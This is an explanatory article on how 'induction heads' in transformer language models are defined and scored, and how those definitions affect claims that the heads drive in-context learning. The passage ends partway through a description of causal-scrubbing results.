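# How Induction Heads Are Defined, and What the Definition Does to Claims About In-Context Learning

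## Induction heads and the claim that they drive in-context learning

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. When the word a model has just read appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the predicted probability of the word that followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described these heads in December 2021. The following March, they proposed that induction heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to predict better without any change to its weights.

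Induction heads have since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses them as a case study in three chapters. But researchers have used the name for more than one thing from the start, and how well the 2022 proposal holds up depends a good deal on which meaning they use.

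### How attention heads move information

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

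Each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token at that position. Every layer of the model reads from this vector and adds something back to it. A standard layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at one position without using any other position. The attention part carries information between positions through several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can delete one head's output and measure the effect on the model's performance, a procedure known as ablation.

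Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each head performs two operations that researchers can study separately. The head first computes a score xᵢᵀ·W_QK·xⱼ for each pair of positions, where xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ is the stream at the same or an earlier position. A normalising step turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head is said to attend to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·W_OV·xⱼ to the stream at position i. The matrix W_QK, built from the head's "query" and "key" weights, determines where the head attends and is called the QK circuit. The matrix W_OV, built from its "value" and "output" weights, determines what the head writes once it attends there and is called the OV circuit.

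### The two-head circuit

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a person who expects repetition will guess that "sat" comes next. With A for "cat" and B for "sat", the general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. B followed A earlier, and A has just appeared again, so the prediction is B. The name "induction head" comes from the pattern's resemblance to inductive reasoning, applied to the text in the prompt rather than to the training data.

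A single head working only from the tokens cannot carry out this rule. Its attention score for a pair of positions depends on what their residual streams contain. In the first layer, they contain little besides the tokens themselves, so nothing marks "sat" as the token that came after "cat". Models with only one attention layer therefore use a cruder method. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens, placing them where general language statistics made them plausible.

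With a second layer, the model can use two heads in sequence. First, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that preceding token into the residual stream. The position of "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with these records and attends to the match at "sat". Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "sat". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first position in the text and adds almost nothing.

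The algorithm is general because it stores no table of word pairs and matches the same way whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by running their two-layer model on repeated strings of random tokens, which were unlike anything in its training, and finding that its induction heads still attended to the right positions.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. The more familiar is few-shot accuracy. The prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new query, and the researcher counts correct answers. The other is the token-loss difference, which compares a model's loss early and late in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and it tends to fall as the context grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues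 (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the difference settled at about 0.4 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early in it. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices did not change their conclusions. They favoured this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they conceded that it does not isolate particular behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, named it "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy, after finding that the two measures respond to the removal of different heads.

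Few-shot tasks also show why induction heads have a rival as an explanation of in-context learning. Suppose a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then gives "fast". The answer, "slow", appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified a small set of heads, now known as function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of ten such heads and inserted the sum into prompts with no examples. Mean accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model could answer when it had examples.

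### From a circuit to a behaviour

Elhage and colleagues named induction heads in 2021, in work on toy models with two attention layers and no MLPs. They could multiply out the weights of these models and check the whole account, in which one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads used its output to compute where to attend. In that setting, "induction head" referred to a mechanism that they could see in the weights. But they already used the term more loosely in the same paper. They described the heads as repeating earlier sequences "both exactly and approximately", and wrote that heads of this sort seemed to be a main source of in-context learning in both large and small language models, with the evidence to come in a second paper.

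In that paper, Olsson and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on the first, admitted that they had been "a bit vague" about the definition. They had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and had used the name for any head in that cluster. They now needed a sharper definition because they wanted to make claims about models with up to 13 billion parameters. Defining induction heads by their circuit was the obvious choice, but tracing circuits through the weights is far harder in models with MLPs and dozens of layers, and they could not yet do it.

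Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a test. The researcher feeds the model a random sequence of tokens, then repeats it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could look like an induction head merely by attending to words that would plausibly come next. Heads meet these criteria to varying degrees, so the scores form a continuum, although Olsson and colleagues saw a clear group well above chance.

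Defining the heads by literal copying was a sensible way around an obstacle, but as the paper acknowledges, it left two further claims to be shown. The first is that the same heads serve a wider purpose in in-context learning, and the second is that they use the circuit known from small models. Neither follows from the definition, because a head could pass the copying test using a different circuit, or mostly do something else on ordinary text.

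### The thesis of 2022 and the grades its authors gave it

The hypothesis is much broader than the definition. Olsson and colleagues suggested that, in large transformers, induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority of all in-context learning". More precisely, they hypothesized that large models contain circuits with the same or a similar mechanism to the two-layer induction heads, and that these circuits implement most in-context learning. In their account, the circuits perform "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" completion, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some internal representation. In one of their illustrations, A and A\* are the same word in two languages, so completing the pattern amounts to translating.

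"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute the majority of it. It rates each claim separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models. The small models have 1 to 6 layers, and the large ones have 4 to 40.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
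|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The word "causal" in the table is based mainly on ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the small models, and in those without MLPs, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference. In-context learning in such a model has to be more or less a sum of what the individual heads add. In models with MLPs, it can also arise from interactions between the MLPs and the heads, which is one reason the grade for "majority" drops to medium. They had no ablations for the large models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model.

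For the large models, the remaining evidence was mostly about timing. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and heads that pass the induction test appeared. More than three quarters of the final in-context learning, by this measure, developed during that period. The two changes coincided in every model with more than one layer, which is hard to attribute to chance.

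Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could easily appear together because of a common cause, and Olsson and colleagues suggested one. The model may be learning to chain heads across layers at that point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also noted that the large models had only about 15 saved snapshots each, too few to date anything closely. Nor does a constant in-context learning score after the jump need to mean a constant mechanism. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so keeping later-token loss the same distance below it may take additional mechanisms. By their own account, the case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the finished model. Given these problems, their "medium" grade for the evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models looks generous, and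 this is the entry in their table that most readers care about.

Later work sometimes repeats the claim without its hedges. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2022 work as arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in transformers, without mentioning model size or the measure used. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the induction circuit in a list of examples as "Two attention heads cooperate to implement in-context learning", although its longer treatment restricts the ablation evidence to attention-only models and notes that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) is more cautious and records a debate over how directly these heads are involved.

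### Three definitions under one name

The term "induction head" has been used in three ways. On the behavioural definition, it is any head that scores high on prefix matching and copying when the model reads repeated random tokens. The mechanistic definition also requires evidence that the head implements the induction circuit, in the simplest case together with a previous-token head. The broad definition counts any head that completes a pattern by matching something similar, though not identical, earlier in the context. The 2022 thesis draws on all three, because it identifies heads by their behaviour, attributes to them a mechanism like the one in the toy models, and assigns them a role that only the broad definition describes.

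If a researcher ablates the twenty heads with the highest behavioural scores and few-shot accuracy falls, those heads matter to the task, but not necessarily because they copy. A head that copies random tokens may do something else when the prompt contains real words. The researcher would also need evidence that the heads use the induction circuit during the task before attributing their contribution to it. Attributing it to fuzzy matching would require a standard of similarity fixed in advance. Without one, almost any head that makes good use of the context could qualify, and no experiment could count against the claim.

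The choice of definition has already led to conflicting conclusions about whether induction heads drive in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt used a behavioural score to identify induction heads in 12 models, then removed them while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as little as when they removed random heads.

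## How the repeated-random-token test labels a head

Experiments like Yin and Steinhardt's use scores from a short test on repeated random tokens. The basic idea has stayed the same since 2022, but researchers disagree about which attention weight to read, whether to also check copying, and how high a head must score to count as an induction head.

### Measuring prefix matching

To build their test, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and wrote the same 25 four times in a row. They put the special token that marks the start of a text at the front, because without it some heads that matched prefixes on real data got unusually low scores. This is probably because an induction head with nothing to match attends to the first position, so that position should hold something neutral. They ran each model on ten such sequences and averaged the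 results.

The simplest test uses only two copies of the random tokens. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 30 sequences, each with a start token, 50 random tokens and one repeat of those 50 tokens. While the model reads a sequence, the researcher records how each head distributes its attention. Only the second copy counts, because nothing in the first copy repeats.

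Let R be the number of tokens in one copy, and let a(i, j) be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The token at position i in the second copy last appeared R positions earlier, at i − R. The token that followed it then is at i − R + 1, and this is where an induction head should attend. The prefix-matching score is the average weight on that position:

prefix-matching score = (1/R) · Σᵢ a(i, i − R + 1), where i runs over the second copy

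In this small example, the five tokens "lamp river seven cloud knife" appear twice after a start token. The table gives invented attention weights for one head as the model reads the second copy.

| Token being read | Token that followed it before | Weight on the token that followed | Weight on the earlier copy of the same token | Weight on the start token | Weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
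| lamp | river | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| river | seven | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| seven | cloud | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cloud | knife | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| knife | lamp | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the token after the first "knife" is the "lamp" that starts the second copy. The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 5 = 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it could see would score about 0.11 here, which is high for a head that favors no token. With 50 tokens per copy, the same head would score about 0.01, so longer sequences distinguish induction heads from heads like this one much better.

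In the fourth copy of the sequence, each token has three earlier occurrences and therefore three correct targets, so a head that splits its attention evenly among them puts only about a third on each. Olsson and colleagues describe their score as the average of all the weights on such targets. Taken literally, that caps a perfect head's score at 0.5 with four copies, compared with 1 with two, so a cut-off chosen for one version of the test does not carry over to the other.

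### What random tokens rule out

Random tokens prevent a head from passing the test by using general language statistics, such as by attending from "Harry" to an earlier "Potter" because "Potter" often follows "Harry". They also make it likely that each token has only one correct target in each earlier copy. If a researcher draws 25 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any token comes up twice is below 1%.

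Researchers usually draw the random tokens from only part of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues sampled from the middle of it to avoid special tokens, and Olsson and colleagues excluded the most and least common tokens. Token frequency may affect the result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested how well five Pythia models copied random words, which they sorted into four groups by how often each word occurs in the training data. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, copied correctly 30% of the time in the rarest group and 67% in the most common. The four larger models got at least 92.9% right in every group. A weak model could therefore appear to have worse induction heads just because the researcher drew rarer tokens, while a stronger one should be less affected.

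Even with random tokens, a head could get a perfect score without matching anything. Since the copies have equal length, it would only need to attend exactly R − 1 positions back every time. Running the test again with a different R would reveal such a head.

The score also depends little on how much context a head matches. Olsson and colleagues found that the simplest induction heads match one preceding token, but that others fuzzily match several. The two kinds behave almost identically when the whole sequence repeats. A head that needs two matching tokens misses only the first position of the second copy, where just one token has repeated, and this lowers its score by 4%.

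### The target is the token after the match

Descriptions of the test sometimes name the wrong target, and the confusion goes back to the 2022 paper. In its formal definition, the head attends to previous tokens that "were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which literally means the token *before* the earlier occurrence of the current token. The next sentence says that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is the one *after* that occurrence. The paper's change log shows that the definition originally, and correctly, said "preceded by the current token". Olsson and colleagues replaced this wording in September 2022 because they thought it was a mistake.

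Elsewhere in the paper, Olsson and colleagues clearly mean the later token, the [B] in [A][B] … [A]. Tom Lieberum, whose comment appears with the paper, also looked for heads that attend from the last [A] back to [B] when he applied the criterion to publicly available models.

A different mistake is to say that the score measures attention to the earlier [A] itself. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) first describe the score correctly, as attention to tokens identical to the one the model should generate next. A few lines later, they describe averaging the weight that each token places on its own preceding occurrence. These descriptions conflict, and the text does not make clear which one matches what they computed.

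The difference is large because attending to the earlier [A] is much easier than attending to [B]. Both [A] positions hold the same token, so a single head can compare them directly. A head that does this is called a duplicate-token head. Finding [B] depends on the record that a previous-token head writes at [B]'s position. In the five-token example, averaging the column for the earlier copy of the same token gives 0.06 instead of 0.70. Anyone using that column would reject a good induction head and accept a duplicate-token head.

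Bayat Makou and colleagues measured attention to both positions. Their prompts contain five random tokens, a sixth that serves as the answer, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the sixth. Their "induction score" is the attention from the last position to the earlier occurrence of the last token. They explain that this is the duplicate-token pattern, that heads carrying out the copy attend one position later, and that the scores are low for this reason. But the tables in their appendix still label heads that pass the duplicate-token criterion as "induction", and a reader who skips the explanation will misunderstand the label.

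Across the five Pythia models, 100 of the 1,088 heads give the correct target at least 0.15 of their attention. Only about 27 are labeled "induction" in the tables, going by the percentages reported for each model. The change of position doesn't explain the whole gap, because the label also depends on how a head's induction score compares with its other scores. The paper's main conclusion holds for both types of head. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether models use the same circuit for rare and common tokens, and heads of either type are overrepresented in the part of the circuit shared across all token frequencies. The evidence is slightly stronger at the correct position, where the result is significant in four of the five models rather than three.

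### Measuring copying

The behavioural definition also includes a copying test, because a head could attend to the right token and then write something unrelated to it. To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens without a repeat. They multiplied the head's output by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on each token's logit, ignoring any effect through later layers. They then subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero, leaving only the raised logits. The score compares the boost to the attended token with the boost to all tokens in the sample.

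They give the range of this ratio as 0 to 0.5. A maximum of 0.5 implies that the attended token counts twice in the denominator. If u(b) is the boost to the attended token b, and the sum runs over every token k in the sample, the recipe comes to:

r = u(b) / (u(b) + Σₖ u(k)), and copying score = 4r − 1

The second step rescales the ratio to run from −1 to 1. Suppose a head attends to "river" and, after subtracting the mean, its effects on the five logits are +3 for "river", +1 for "seven", and −1, −1 and −2 for the rest. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 3 and 1. The ratio is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, and the copying score is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5.

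Because the test discards negative values, a head that pushes "river" down and a head that leaves it at the average both get a boost of zero for that token, so both score −1. A head that raises all 25 tokens equally also scores close to −1, rather than zero. A negative score therefore shows that a head does not copy, but not that it works against copying.

Chen and colleagues changed the copying test, which affects how their results should be interpreted. They ran it on the repeated sequences and measured the head's effect on the correct next token, whatever the head was attending to. They expressed this effect as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the effect on 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence. A head that does not favour the correct token scores about zero.

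The two recipes can disagree about the same head. A head that always attends to the immediately preceding token and copies it scores well on the 2022 test, because it raises the logit of whichever token it attends to. It scores around zero on the newer test, because the preceding token is not the one that should come next. The opposite can also happen, because the newer test's z-score ignores the size of a head's output. A head that writes very little can score high if its output points towards the right token.

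### Variants of the two scores

Many researchers use only the attention half of the test. TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for studying the internals of transformers, returns the attention weights for a whole sequence as a grid. In a two-copy sequence, the correct targets all lie on one diagonal of this grid, so a line or two of code can average the weights along it to give an induction score with no copying term.

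Raw attention can be misleading because a head can give a position most of its attention and still write almost nothing if the value vector there is very short. A value-weighted score corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In the five-token example, suppose the start token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others. The weight on the correct target then rises from 0.60 to about 0.77 when the model reads "cloud", and the average over all five tokens rises from 0.70 to about 0.82. The correction mostly raises the scores of heads that attend to the start token when no other token is a clear match. It still does not show whether the head's output favours the attended token.

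Copying can also be scored from the model's weights alone. Multiplying the embedding, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding gives a matrix that maps each attended token to its effect on every logit. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to some mixture of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it. The score is Σλ / Σ|λ|, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues, so it is 1 when all of them are positive and −1 when all are negative. Olsson and colleagues used it to check their behavioural copying score, and the two correlated well in small attention-only models. The calculation assumes that the head's input consists only of token embeddings, which is less realistic in later layers of a large model, where the residual stream contains much other information.

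### Leaving out the copying score

Doan and colleagues chose their induction heads by prefix matching alone and, unlike many others, gave a reason, citing a 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. By Doan and colleagues' account, Bansal's team removed heads in ascending order of copying score, and the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. If a few specialised heads had done all the copying, capacity would have barely fallen until near the end. The steady decline suggests that nearly every head copies a little. Doan and colleagues conclude that a high prefix-matching score distinguishes induction heads more cleanly than a high copying score does, and note that Crosbie and Shutova (2025) made the same choice.

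This is a good argument against identifying induction heads by their copying scores alone, but a weaker one for ignoring those scores. The 2022 definition uses them to reject heads that find the right token but fail to promote it. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which a test based on prefix matching alone would label as induction heads. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and stated that they are not induction heads, but left open what they do.

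How much this distorts a result depends on the length of the list. Anti-copying heads were few, and in Olsson and colleagues' data the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores were especially likely to have positive copying scores too. A few heads that do not copy could make little difference in a list of a hundred. But ablation studies often remove only ten or twenty heads, and two or three that do not copy could be a sizeable share of those. Computing the copying score takes little extra effort once the model has run, so a study that attributes its results to copying seems to have little reason to leave it out.

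### Where to draw the line

Both scores vary continuously, so labeling a head as an induction head requires choosing a threshold. The choice is fairly easy in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that the distribution of scores was sharper there than in their full-size models, where the line between induction heads and other heads is harder to draw.

A common solution is to take a fixed share of heads, such as the top 1%, 2% or 3% by prefix-matching score. Doan and colleagues took the top 3% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and got 31 heads. The top 2% would be about 20 and the top 1% about 10. These counts depend only on the size of the model, not on what its heads do. Applying a 2% cutoff to an untrained network with 1,024 heads would also label about 20 of them induction heads. So would applying it to a one-layer model with that many heads, which cannot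 contain the two-head circuit at all. Ranking heads within a model therefore cannot show whether it has any induction heads or whether it has more of them than another model.

An absolute threshold, such as the 0.15 that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it can return zero heads. However, its strictness depends on the recipe. A head that gives 0.15 of its attention to the right place is far above chance in a sequence of 100 tokens, but in the five-token example it would score barely higher than a head that attends evenly to everything.

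Requiring a high rank on both scores is stricter. Chen and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the same model that Meta trained to follow instructions. They were studying why models give in to users who state a wrong answer, and had found a group of heads that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt. To check whether these were just induction heads copying the user's answer, they classified a head as an induction head only if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying.

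Because the cutoff is the 95th percentile, about 51 of the 1,024 heads exceed it on each score. If the scores were unrelated, about 2.6 heads (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,024) would exceed it on both. Chen and colleagues found seven. An overlap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in a hundred, so the two scores seem to be related among the highest-scoring heads. However, some of the agreement comes from how they measured copying. A head can hardly promote the correct next token without attending to it at least a little, which ties their copying score to prefix matching.

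About 44 of the 51 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores missed the copying cut-off. Many of them may still copy moderately well without reaching the top 5% for copying, particularly if copying is as widespread as Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggests. A study that took the top 5% by prefix matching alone would have labelled all 51 as induction heads, about seven times as many as the joint rule.

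None of the ten strongest opinion heads passed both tests, and all ten had copying scores near zero. Heads with no tendency to promote the right token would fail any reasonable copying threshold, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that these are not typical induction heads does not depend on using the 95th percentile as the cut-off.

### How far the labels agree

Researchers who have compared ways of labelling heads in the same model have found that the resulting lists only partly overlap. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, is a useful case because Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit in it by hand in 2023. The circuit handles sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. They named the heads in it after their roles, including previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight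 Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) starts from these names and scores all the heads again.

By these scores, there were more previous-token and induction heads than Wang and colleagues had listed. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore added the matching label to any head in the top ten for either role, unless it already had a different role in the circuit. They agreed with Wang and colleagues on two of the three duplicate-token heads and replaced the third with the highest-scoring head. Some disagreement is expected, because Wang and colleagues looked for heads that matter for one kind of sentence, while these scores come from a general test. But it means that two papers can use "the induction heads of GPT-2 small" to refer to different sets of heads.

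The rules described so far pick out very different shares of a model's heads:

| Study | Models | Rule for "induction head" | Heads labelled | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Above the 95th percentile on prefix matching and copying | 7 of 1,024 | 0.7% |
| Doan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Top 3% on prefix matching | 31 of 1,024 | 3% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, appendix tables | Five Pythia models | Attention to the earlier copy of the same token, compared with other roles | About 27 of 1,088 | 2.5% |
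| Bayat Makou and colleagues, correct target | Five Pythia models | At least 0.15 of attention on the token that followed | 100 of 1,088 | 9% |

Differences between the models explain some of this spread, but not the gap between the first two rows, which describe two versions of one model with the same number of heads.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested how much their labels depend on the chosen thresholds and the random tokens drawn. They sort every head into one of four roles. A head is an induction head, a previous-token head or a "sink" that mostly attends to the start token if the relevant attention weight passes a threshold and clearly exceeds the others. Most of the remaining heads count as diffuse. When they halved or doubled the three thresholds, between 7% and 35% of the labels changed. With the thresholds fixed, labels agreed across draws of random tokens for only 77% to 87%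 of heads.

Switching from the duplicate-token position to the correct one left 86.9% of labels the same, but this high overall agreement is compatible with substantial disagreement about which heads are induction heads. Sinks and diffuse heads make up between 71% and 94% of the heads in these models, and most of them keep the same label whichever position the researcher reads. About 143 heads (13%) changed label, which is several times the number originally labeled as induction heads.

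Even a very short list of top-scoring heads can include one whose label is doubtful. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied a two-layer attention-only model, the setting in which the circuit is best understood, and took the two highest-scoring heads in the second layer as the induction heads. By their measure of how well the weights of two heads fit together, only the first had a strong connection to the previous-token heads.

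## What a check of the circuit establishes

The mechanistic definition requires a strong connection to a previous-token head. To check for one, a researcher traces a token's information through the previous-token head and into a later head's attention score, then works out whether the weights along that path match identical tokens. This takes more effort than a test on random tokens, but unlike a behavioural score, it can show how a head finds its target.

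### Matching through a previous-token head

A head computes each attention score from two vectors, a query at the current position and a key at the position it might attend to. Both come from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can affect them. Researchers call this K-composition when the output feeds into the keys and Q-composition when it feeds into the queries.

The simplest induction head uses only K-composition. The previous-token head has already written information about the token at position j − 1 into the stream at position j. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, the vector that represents it at the start of the model, this information adds the following term to the score between positions i and j:

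e(tᵢ)ᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(prev) · e(tⱼ₋₁)

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV(prev) to the previous-token head. The term compares the current token with the token at position j − 1. It does not depend on the token at j, which is the one the induction head will copy.

Computing the term for every pair of tokens gives a square matrix, W, with a row for each token the model might be reading and a column for each token that might come before the target. In an induction head, the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, should be large compared with the rest. Olsson and colleagues call such a matrix "same-matching".

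Take a vocabulary of three tokens and this invented W:

| Token being read | Target preceded by "lamp" | Target preceded by "river" | Target preceded by "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| river | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| seven | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The model has read "lamp river seven lamp" and is now at the second "lamp". The head looks up the first row of W for each position, using the token that the previous-token head recorded there:

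| Position | Token there | Recorded token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | river | lamp | 4 | 0.920 |
| 3 | seven | river | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | lamp | seven | 1 | 0.046 |

The head puts 92% of its attention on "river", and its OV circuit then raises the logit for "river". If the keys held each position's own token instead of the preceding one, the same W would send 48% of the attention to each "lamp" and less than 1% to "river". The head would then be a duplicate-token head, which differs from this one only in that its keys are not shifted by one position.

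### Reading the match from the weights

Olsson and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so W has more than four billion entries, too many to inspect by eye. They summarise it with its eigenvalues, as in the copying test on the OV circuit. Here, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to some mixture of tokens that matches itself. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues always equals its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the small matrix above, the eigenvalues are 5, 3 and 3, and both sums are 11. The trace of W is therefore the total, over the whole vocabulary, of how strongly each token matches itself.

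In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues turn this into a score for each head. They first measure how much attention every head in the earlier layers gives to the previous token, averaged over a sample text. Next, they compute the matrix W that links each of those heads to the head being scored. They then add these matrices, giving more weight to the earlier heads that attend most to the previous token, and take the trace of the sum. The first step requires running the model, but the later steps use only its results and the model's weights.

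Neither the eigenvalues nor the trace can prove that a head matches tokens. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the first token's score with itself is negative. The trace also excludes every entry off the diagonal. If every entry of W were 1, the trace would be positive, but the head would attend to all positions equally. Both measures are summary statistics and work best alongside direct observation of what the head does.

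In the small models from the 2021 work, the two kinds of evidence agree. Olsson and colleagues report that in every induction head there, the previous-token term drives the attention and the OV circuit copies. In their own small attention-only models, the trace correlates well with the prefix-matching score.

Even so, the circuit in the best-studied toy model was more complex than it first looked. The original diagram of the connections between its heads showed one previous-token head feeding the induction heads and nothing else of note, because a bug had filtered out other kinds of connection. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

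### Other routes to the same behaviour

A head that reads from several preceding tokens can match longer prefixes. In the pattern [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], it matches both A and B in order, which helps when B alone has been followed by several different tokens. The keys must then record the previous two tokens. The queries must carry the previous token as well as the current one, so the circuit also uses Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues treat this as a more sophisticated version of the same circuit.

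They also describe a different route, pointer arithmetic, which relies on Q-composition and for which they had seen evidence in GPT-2. At each position in the text, GPT-2 adds a vector encoding that position to the residual stream. In the "lamp" example, an earlier head at position 4 attends to the first "lamp" and copies its position, 1, into the stream at position 4. The induction head's query turns this 1 into a 2, so the head attends to position 2, where "river" is. The head finds "river" without any record of what came before it.

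On repeated random tokens, the two routes produce the same attention pattern and the same copying. The first needs a previous-token head and the second needs a duplicate-token head, so deleting one or the other should show which route a model uses. The trace measure would not detect the second route, because it counts only matches that arrive through the keys from previous-token heads. In a model where pointer arithmetic is possible, a low trace is therefore weak evidence that a head is not an induction head.

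It is impossible in models that do not add position vectors to the residual stream. These include Olsson and colleagues' own models and models with rotary position encoding, a common design that rotates the queries and keys inside each head instead.

### How much of a two-layer model the circuit explains

Finding the circuit in a head's weights does not show how much of the head's behavior the circuit explains. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tested this in two-layer attention-only models that it had trained. Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The models reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

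The Redwood researchers replaced a head's real attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from deleting the head. For example, if deleting a head raises the loss by 0.10 and idealising it raises the loss by 0.01, the idealised version recovers 90% of the difference. An idealised previous-token head that attended only to the previous token recovered 99%. An idealised induction head that attended to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%.

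The previous-token head in these models therefore does almost exactly what its name suggests. The induction head mostly does too, but about a quarter of its effect remains unexplained. Looser matching may account for some of that quarter, since Scherlis also reports that the OV circuit does some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings. The experiment only replaced attention patterns, so it does not show whether the induction head builds its queries and keys in the way the circuit account describes.

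Redwood addressed that question in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. In causal scrubbing, a researcher hypothesizes which paths through a model matter, then runs the model and replaces the activations on every other path with activations from a different, randomly chosen text. If the other paths are irrelevant, the model should predict about as well as before.

The model had two layers with eight heads each. The researchers picked out two induction heads and one previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. They measured the loss only at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to improve on predictions from common word pairs. They did not check whether induction would give the right answer at each position. The model's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers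 expressed all later results as a share of this 0.053 increase.

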